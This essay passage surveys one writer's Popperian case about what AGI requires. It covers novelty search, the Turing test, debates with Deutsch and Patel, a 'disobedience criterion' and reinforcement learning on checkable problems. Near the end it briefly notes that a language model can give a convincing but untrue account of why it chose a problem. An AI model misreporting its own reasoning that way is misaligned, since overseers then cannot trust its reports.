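Nielson takes the idea of open-endedness largely from Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher who argues that fixed objectives can prevent discovery. Stanley came to this view partly through Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting the computer vary them. He once bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, and the eyes became the wheels. Someone trying to breed a car from the start would have had no reason to choose the face.

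Stanley and Joel Lehman tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze and published the results in 2011. An evolutionary algorithm bred neural networks to steer the robots. One version favoured robots that finished nearest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished far from where earlier robots had. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot on the right path had to move away from the exit first. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 attempts. The version that aimed for the exit solved it in 3, no better than choosing robots at random, which solved it in 4. In another experiment, two-legged robots bred for novelty walked about 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for robots bred to walk far.

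Campbell had noticed a similar problem much earlier. The Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems, kept steps that made a statement look more like its target and discarded steps that made it look less similar. Campbell points out that the program therefore missed roundabout proofs, in a passage that Nielson quotes and *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) discusses. In *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, Channon (1996) goes further and argues for dropping the measure of fitness altogether, because nobody can specify what intelligence is and so nobody can write a score that rewards it.

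This argument applies to machine learning because training normally works by lowering a loss that somebody has chosen. If the steps towards an explainer don't look like progress on any loss we can write down, training could keep lowering the loss indefinitely without producing an explainer. But the maze experiment is only modest support for this. Lehman and Stanley chose to measure novelty by a robot's final position, which is sensible for a maze but not for most other problems. When they removed part of the outer wall, robots could stop in new places outside the maze, and novelty search rarely found the exit. Novelty within a maze also runs out, because a maze contains a limited number of places.

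Nielson interviewed Stanley in October 2024. In their notes, Nielson and Johansen ask how an algorithm can detect novelty, whether creativity is a search algorithm, and whether Nielson can find a counterexample to Stanley's thesis. The first question is the hardest for anyone who wants to build an open-ended program, because random noise is always new but never interesting, and nobody knows how to define the difference in general.

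### Where conjectures might come from

Popper says a lot about how to criticise a conjecture but little about how anyone thinks of one. Deutsch approaches this problem through Thomas Edison's remark that genius is one per cent inspiration and ninety-nine per cent perspiration. Thinking of the electric light was inspiration, but a machine could do the perspiration of trying thousands of materials for the filament.

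Nielson holds that some program could do everything a brain does, so inspiration must be an algorithm too. Episode 79 discusses how that algorithm would differ from perspiration and whether it would also use perspiration. It probably would, since people with good ideas usually try many bad ones first. One way to distinguish the two is that perspiration uses candidates and a test that somebody has already fixed, whereas inspiration can change both. By that definition, AlphaGo's search is perspiration, even when its results are surprising.

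Nielson also disagrees with the blog post on blind variation about what Campbell meant by "blind". Campbell held that new knowledge needs blind variation. Nielson reads him as saying that a program guided by rules of thumb is still blind if the rules might be wrong. The post replies that rules of thumb only apply what someone already knows, and that on Campbell's view the discovery comes from blind search among the options that remain. The post's reading seems closer to the passages it quotes. But neither reading explains where a new rule of thumb comes from.

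In 2024 Nielson turned to Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who argues that analogy is at the core of thinking. Darwin, for example, used an analogy with pigeon breeding to arrive at natural selection. Breeders change pigeons by choosing which birds mate, and he suggested that the struggle to survive does something similar without a breeder. One question in the notes to episode 85 is whether Hofstadter's theory is induction in disguise. It need not be, because the analogy only suggested the idea, and Darwin had to find out separately whether it was true. According to a later episode, number 127, Hofstadter's picture of the mind as a system of feedback loops that refer to themselves may be a useful way to think about where conjectures come from.

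Hofstadter also tried to program his theory by writing Copycat with Melanie Mitchell. It solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" Since no letter follows z, the program has to interpret the puzzle differently, and it sometimes finds the neat answer wyz, which treats the alphabet as running backwards. This is a small reinterpretation, though within a letter domain that its programmers designed.

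Nielson found another possible ingredient in the work of Richard Byrne, who studies the intelligence of great apes. Byrne calls the ability to work with mental models "insight", and looks for behaviour that neither genes nor trial and error can explain. For instance, mountain gorillas eat stinging nettles by stripping the leaves, folding them so that the stings are inside, and putting the bundle in their mouths. Deutsch concentrates on the separate gestures in skills like this and on the apes' failure to understand what each one does, while Byrne is more interested in the whole skill and the flexibility an ape needs to put together a plan for a new goal.

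In Byrne's theory, animal insight was a necessary precursor to human insight, and people use both. Nielson says that if this is right, it matters for AGI. Deutsch treats generality as a threshold, and Byrne describes a stage that evolution had to pass through before reaching it. A program that built useful models of its surroundings but explained nothing would then be a step towards AGI, not just a better tool. In January 2022, Nielson thought the machine learning of the time could not match animal intelligence.

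### Requirements without an algorithm

Nielson offers requirements for AGI (explanation, universality and open-endedness) and some suggestions about where to look, but no algorithm. Other followers of Popper don't have one either. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019) says that deep learning will never lead to AGI because it doesn't implement conjecture and criticism. It recommends working out how the mind does this before trying to program it, but doesn't say how to program it. Nielson can't use this argument against deep learning, because he and Elton class both deep learning and AGI as variation and selection.

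A list of requirements is still useful if people can tell when a program meets them. A critic might say they can't, because "creativity" and "understanding" are so vague that no achievement would have to count as either. Nielson should take this objection seriously by his own standards. His "ratchet" allows repairs to a theory only if they make it more testable, and in episode 93 he extends this demand to philosophical theories, calling it "checkability". He says that defending a theory by making it vaguer, which he calls "vague-maning", is "worse than dogmatism".

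Nielson's best candidate for what machine learning lacks is the ability to create explanations. The claim is bold, because a single new explanation from a machine learning program would refute it. But Nielson would have to say in advance what he would accept as a new explanation. His framework suggests that it should be hard to vary and have reach, and that its central idea should not have come from the programmers or the training data. AlphaGo's play lacks reach. The flatworm model is a harder case, which people could settle by checking what else the model predicts and how much of the model its designers built in.

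Universality is as hard to test in programs as in people, and no list of successes would establish it. Open-endedness is also hard to test, because a process that still produces new things may later stop. The practical test of Nielson's view is therefore whether programs produce explanations. If a program met the conditions and he then called its work mere perspiration, he would be making the kind of repair that his ratchet rules out.

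## Nielson's response to language models, and the evidence since

Nielson's practical test is whether a program produces explanations. This is harder to apply to language models than to AlphaGo, which gave no reasons for its moves, because a language model will explain almost anything when asked. A chatbot can say why a Go move is good, but the reason may come from something a person wrote in its training text. To meet Nielson's requirement, the model would have to create an explanation that nobody had already supplied.

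### LaMDA and the Turing test

In September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Nielson reconsidered the Turing test in light of a claim by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In the usual version of the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Deutsch objects in *The Beginning of Infinity* that the judge has to decide without any explanation of how the machine works. If programmers wrote the clever replies in advance, the conversation shows only that the programmers are clever. In April 2023 Nielson discussed the limits of language models with the podcaster Lulie Tanett. Tanett's *AGI (with David Deutsch)* (2023) lists "why the Turing Test is not a test" among its topics.

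Nielson thinks more highly of the Turing test. In the notes to *Episode 50*, listed on Chartable, he complains that people often misunderstand Deutsch's critique, and that some of Deutsch's fans disparage the test in ways that make no sense. He asks why people can tell so easily, just by talking to someone, whether they are dealing with an intelligent being. A likely reason is that the judge can invent a game, change its rules halfway through and ask what follows, so nobody can prepare all the answers beforehand.

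His "Turing Test 2.0" formalises the test and removes the deception. In the original, a machine has to pass for human, so it must hide any ability that people lack, and it can gain by being evasive. In 2014 a chatbot persuaded a third of the judges at a London contest that it was human, partly by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy whose mistakes they were willing to excuse. If the judge knows from the start that they are talking to a machine, such tricks don't help, and the judge can concentrate on what the machine understands.

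Lemoine's experience counts against the claim that people judge accurately, since he talked to LaMDA at length and came away convinced. Chatbots have become much better at conversation since then. Removing the deception doesn't solve this problem, because a judge who knows they are talking to a machine still has to decide whether a good answer is the machine's own.

### Patel's objection to the threshold

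In January 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published "Contra David Deutsch on AI", an essay attacking the theory behind Nielson's requirements. Nielson spent three episodes on it in early 2023. Patel's *Essays* page summarizes his objection, which is that the universal-explainer hypothesis can't explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. Under his alternative, the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis", intelligence is a matter of degree and depends on the hardware. If this is right, evolution may have got from apes to people largely by enlarging the brain, and developers might get from chatbots to AGI by enlarging the network, without first needing a breakthrough in philosophy.

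Patel put his objections to Deutsch in an interview, *David Deutsch*. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, meaning they can't, for instance, find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether such people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, except in cases of brain damage, their software, meaning their ideas and culture, holds them back, and that they could learn. Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that researchers haven't identified.

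Patel has the stronger argument here, because an explanation that relies on an unidentified trait is easy to vary and could account for any correlation. But the evidence from twins counts less against universality than he supposes. Deutsch accepts that hardware limits speed and memory. A slow computer can run the same programs as a fast one, so some people could be born quicker learners than others even if everyone could in principle understand anything. Nielson raises this possibility in the notes to the first of the three episodes, where he asks whether proof that some people learn faster would refute the hypothesis.

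Animals are a harder case. Patel described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping at the handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. That looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch attributed it to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes, which would lead the next cat to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He said a wolf can't tell a story, which is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

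Language models tell stories on request. Deutsch could answer that they derive these stories from others in their training text, which must often be true. But then telling a story is no longer enough to show creativity, and we have to find out how the storyteller arrived at the story.

Nielson did not fully side with either camp. Chartable's *Episode 54* describes the second episode as a criticism of Patel's hypothesis, and credits Patel with admitting that it is problematic. One obvious problem is that elephants have larger brains than people. In the third episode, Nielson criticised Brett Hall, a follower of Deutsch who argues that everyone has the same capacity to learn and that people differ only in their interests. Nielson also said how much he liked Hall's theory.

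### Sparks of AGI

In May 2023, Nielson revisited "Creative Blocks" and said that AI had never seemed so exciting. He also asked whether the field was really any closer to "true universal intelligence", and which of Deutsch's claims now looked weaker. Six months later he reviewed "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper in which Microsoft researchers reported experiments with an early version of GPT-4. In one, they asked the model to draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram, and the result was crude but recognisable. They then deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, and it attached the horn to the head. After many more tests, in subjects from mathematics to law, they concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI.

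Nielson compared the paper with criticisms by Melanie Mitchell, who had written Copycat with Hofstadter. Mitchell generally objects that the tests don't support claims of this kind. A model may solve a problem because its training text contains a similar one, and outsiders can't check this if the developer keeps the text secret. The same model may also fail when someone rewords the problem.

Even perfect tests would not have settled Nielson's question. The Microsoft researchers defined intelligence as a collection of abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, which a program can have to a greater or lesser degree. An "incomplete AGI" makes sense under that definition but not under Deutsch's, because he treats generality as a threshold.

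In June 2024, Dan Gish, a listener whom Nielson had met on Twitter, suggested that people may not be universal explainers, able to understand anything, because nobody understands in detail how a language model produces its answers. My Podcast Data describes the resulting episode as Nielson's attempt to give Gish "an honest answer". One possible answer comes from Deutsch, who told Patel that people's only inherent limits are speed and memory, and that technology can extend both. Researchers have explained some small parts of language models, so the rest may be difficult to understand rather than impossible. This answer preserves the hypothesis that people are universal explainers, but makes it no easier to test.

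### The argument from obedience

Other followers of Deutsch dismiss language models more readily. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, argue that AI works by the induction that Popper rejected, because training raises the probability of whatever agrees with the data. This confuses two kinds of probability. Popper denied that observations make a universal theory more probable. A language model estimates how likely a word is to come next, and he did not object to estimates of that kind. Nielson can't use this argument, since he accepts that machine learning is a kind of statistical induction. A more common claim, which also appears in the forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, is that language models only remix their training text. This is at least a claim about what the models produce, so new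 results could refute it.

A third argument concerns obedience. Deutsch regards disobedience as important, and it was one of the main topics, along with the inevitability of AGI, when he and the investor Naval Ravikant appeared on a podcast in March 2023 (Ferriss (2023), in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). According to this argument, a person can reject a task, question its assumptions or work on something else, and new explanations often begin this way because they contradict what everyone has learned. An AI program does what its users and developers want, and developers consider more reliable obedience an improvement. By this "disobedience criterion", AI is the opposite of a mind, and such improvements move it further from AGI.

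Nielson discussed the argument with Gish in May 2025. He asked what it means to call AI the opposite of human intelligence because it obeys, and whether it "really, truly" makes sense to deny that the work of OpenAI or DeepMind is at least an important stepping stone towards human-level creativity. In November 2025 he went further and criticised the disobedience criterion in an episode about beliefs. In their notes, Nielson and Johansen explain that he used the criterion to illustrate the value and dangers of "mythic belief systems", which people need but which can confuse them.

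There are good reasons to reject the criterion as it stands. Cats and faulty printers disobey without being universal explainers, and a physicist who works on whatever problem her supervisor assigns is still a universal explainer. A language model's obedience also comes largely from the later stages of training, in which developers reward it for following instructions but could instead reward it for refusing them. Its obedience is therefore evidence of what the developers wanted, but weak evidence of what such a program could do. The criterion makes more sense if it means that an AGI must be able to criticise its own aims and choose its own problems, which would sometimes lead it to disobey.

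In August 2022, Nielson described how genes use pleasure and pain to align people's interests with their own. He asked what would stop developers from doing something similar to an AGI, and whether they should do it. If people can be universal explainers even though their first desires came from their genes, a program whose first aims came from training could be one too, provided it could revise those aims.

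Nielson seems to have become less certain about the route to AGI. In 2021 he said flatly that AI was not a path to AGI, but by 2025 he questioned whether anyone could reasonably rule it out even as a stepping stone. He had meanwhile studied Stanley's work, in which a stepping stone need not resemble what it leads to, just as the alien's face didn't resemble the car it led to. Language models could therefore lead to an explainer without explaining anything themselves. This puts in doubt the second half of Nielson's conclusion, that progress in machine learning is not progress towards AGI, but it doesn't affect his claim that existing programs fall short of AGI.

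He remained unsympathetic to predictions of disaster. In a 2026 episode, "The Rational Doomers", he and Johansen asked why people who consider themselves especially rational expect an AI apocalypse, and what assumptions lie behind their pessimism. His theory of AGI can't settle whether AI will cause a disaster, because a program could do a great deal of harm without being a universal explainer.

### Trial and error in language models

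Gradient descent was a weak example of variation and selection, because it never compares rivals. Reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check is a much better one. The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as writing code that has to pass certain tests. It chooses its words partly at random so that the attempts differ, and a checking program scores each one 1 or 0. In a simple version of the method, each attempt then contributes a change to the weights:

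change in weights = step size × (score − average score) × slope of the attempt's log-probability

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so the bracket is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The changes make the successful attempts more likely next time and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every bracket is zero and the model learns nothing. The checker can therefore select only among ideas the model already has some chance of producing. But that chance can grow, because methods the model learns on easier problems may help it solve harder ones.

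This is the strongest reply to the claim that language models only remix. Predicting text rewards a model for resembling what people have written, whereas a checker rewards whatever works, even if nobody has written it down. AlphaGo's training had the same two stages, and it learned the value of move 37 in the second.

The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* includes the broader argument that evolution selected brains for generally useful algorithms, and that a huge number of computer chips and some reinforcement learning could do the same. Nielson can hardly object in principle, since his own framework treats evolution and machine learning as versions of one process. The Deep Dish replies that the result will be a "spiky" frontier, with superhuman performance in some areas and much weaker performance in others. One would expect this if training works best where a computer can mark the answers.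 But this describes the present method, and doesn't show that the weaker areas will stay weak.

### What a proof would show

Mathematics suits this kind of training particularly well, because software can check every step of a proof. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The first proof of an open problem can't have been in the training text, so it is new knowledge by any ordinary standard. A follower of Deutsch might credit the people who chose the problem, or the earlier mathematicians whose techniques the program used. But we credit human mathematicians with their proofs even when they use other people's techniques on problems that other people chose.

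It is less clear that a proof is an explanation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Their proof showed that the theorem is true but gave little idea why. Other proofs do show why, and they have reach, because mathematicians can use the central idea elsewhere. To apply Nielson's requirements to a machine's proof, we have to read it and see what other mathematicians can do with it. A proof whose main idea was new and solved further problems would come very close to refuting his claim that machine learning doesn't create explanations. Even a proof that doesn't show why its theorem is true is more than a predictive rule of thumb, which is how he and Elton described most of what machine learning produced in 2021.

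Proofs are weaker evidence that a program meets the other requirements. If a person picked the theorem, the program didn't choose its own problem. A proof also doesn't show universality, since a program could be excellent at mathematics and still be unable to work out why a hospital is full.

### Deutsch and quantum gravity

Deutsch still distinguishes sharply between language models and minds. In September 2025, Sana's *David Deutsch* summarised an interview in which Deutsch contrasted real understanding with pattern matching and said that tools enhance human intelligence but don't replace it. Later that month, he joined Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, live from Oxford while Altman was speaking in Berlin, according to Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain how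 it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that he would, as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* also reports.

Deutsch gives his reasons in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He says that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking mainly consists of choosing motivations rather than turning "prompts into output". A solution to quantum gravity alone would therefore not be enough for him. A physicist who solved it would usually have found the problem interesting, tried several approaches and abandoned most of them, and Deutsch wants to know whether the machine did anything similar.

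The judges would also have to check the story against a record of what the model did, because a language model can write a convincing account of why it chose a problem whether or not the account is true. If a user had told the model to work on quantum gravity, the honest answer to Altman's last question would be that the user had asked it to.

The test is also demanding because a computer can't check a theory of quantum gravity as it can check a mathematical proof, and physicists may be unable to perform the experiments that would distinguish one theory from another. A model would have to find its own grounds for criticising its guesses, such as whether a theory solves the problem without arbitrary adjustments.
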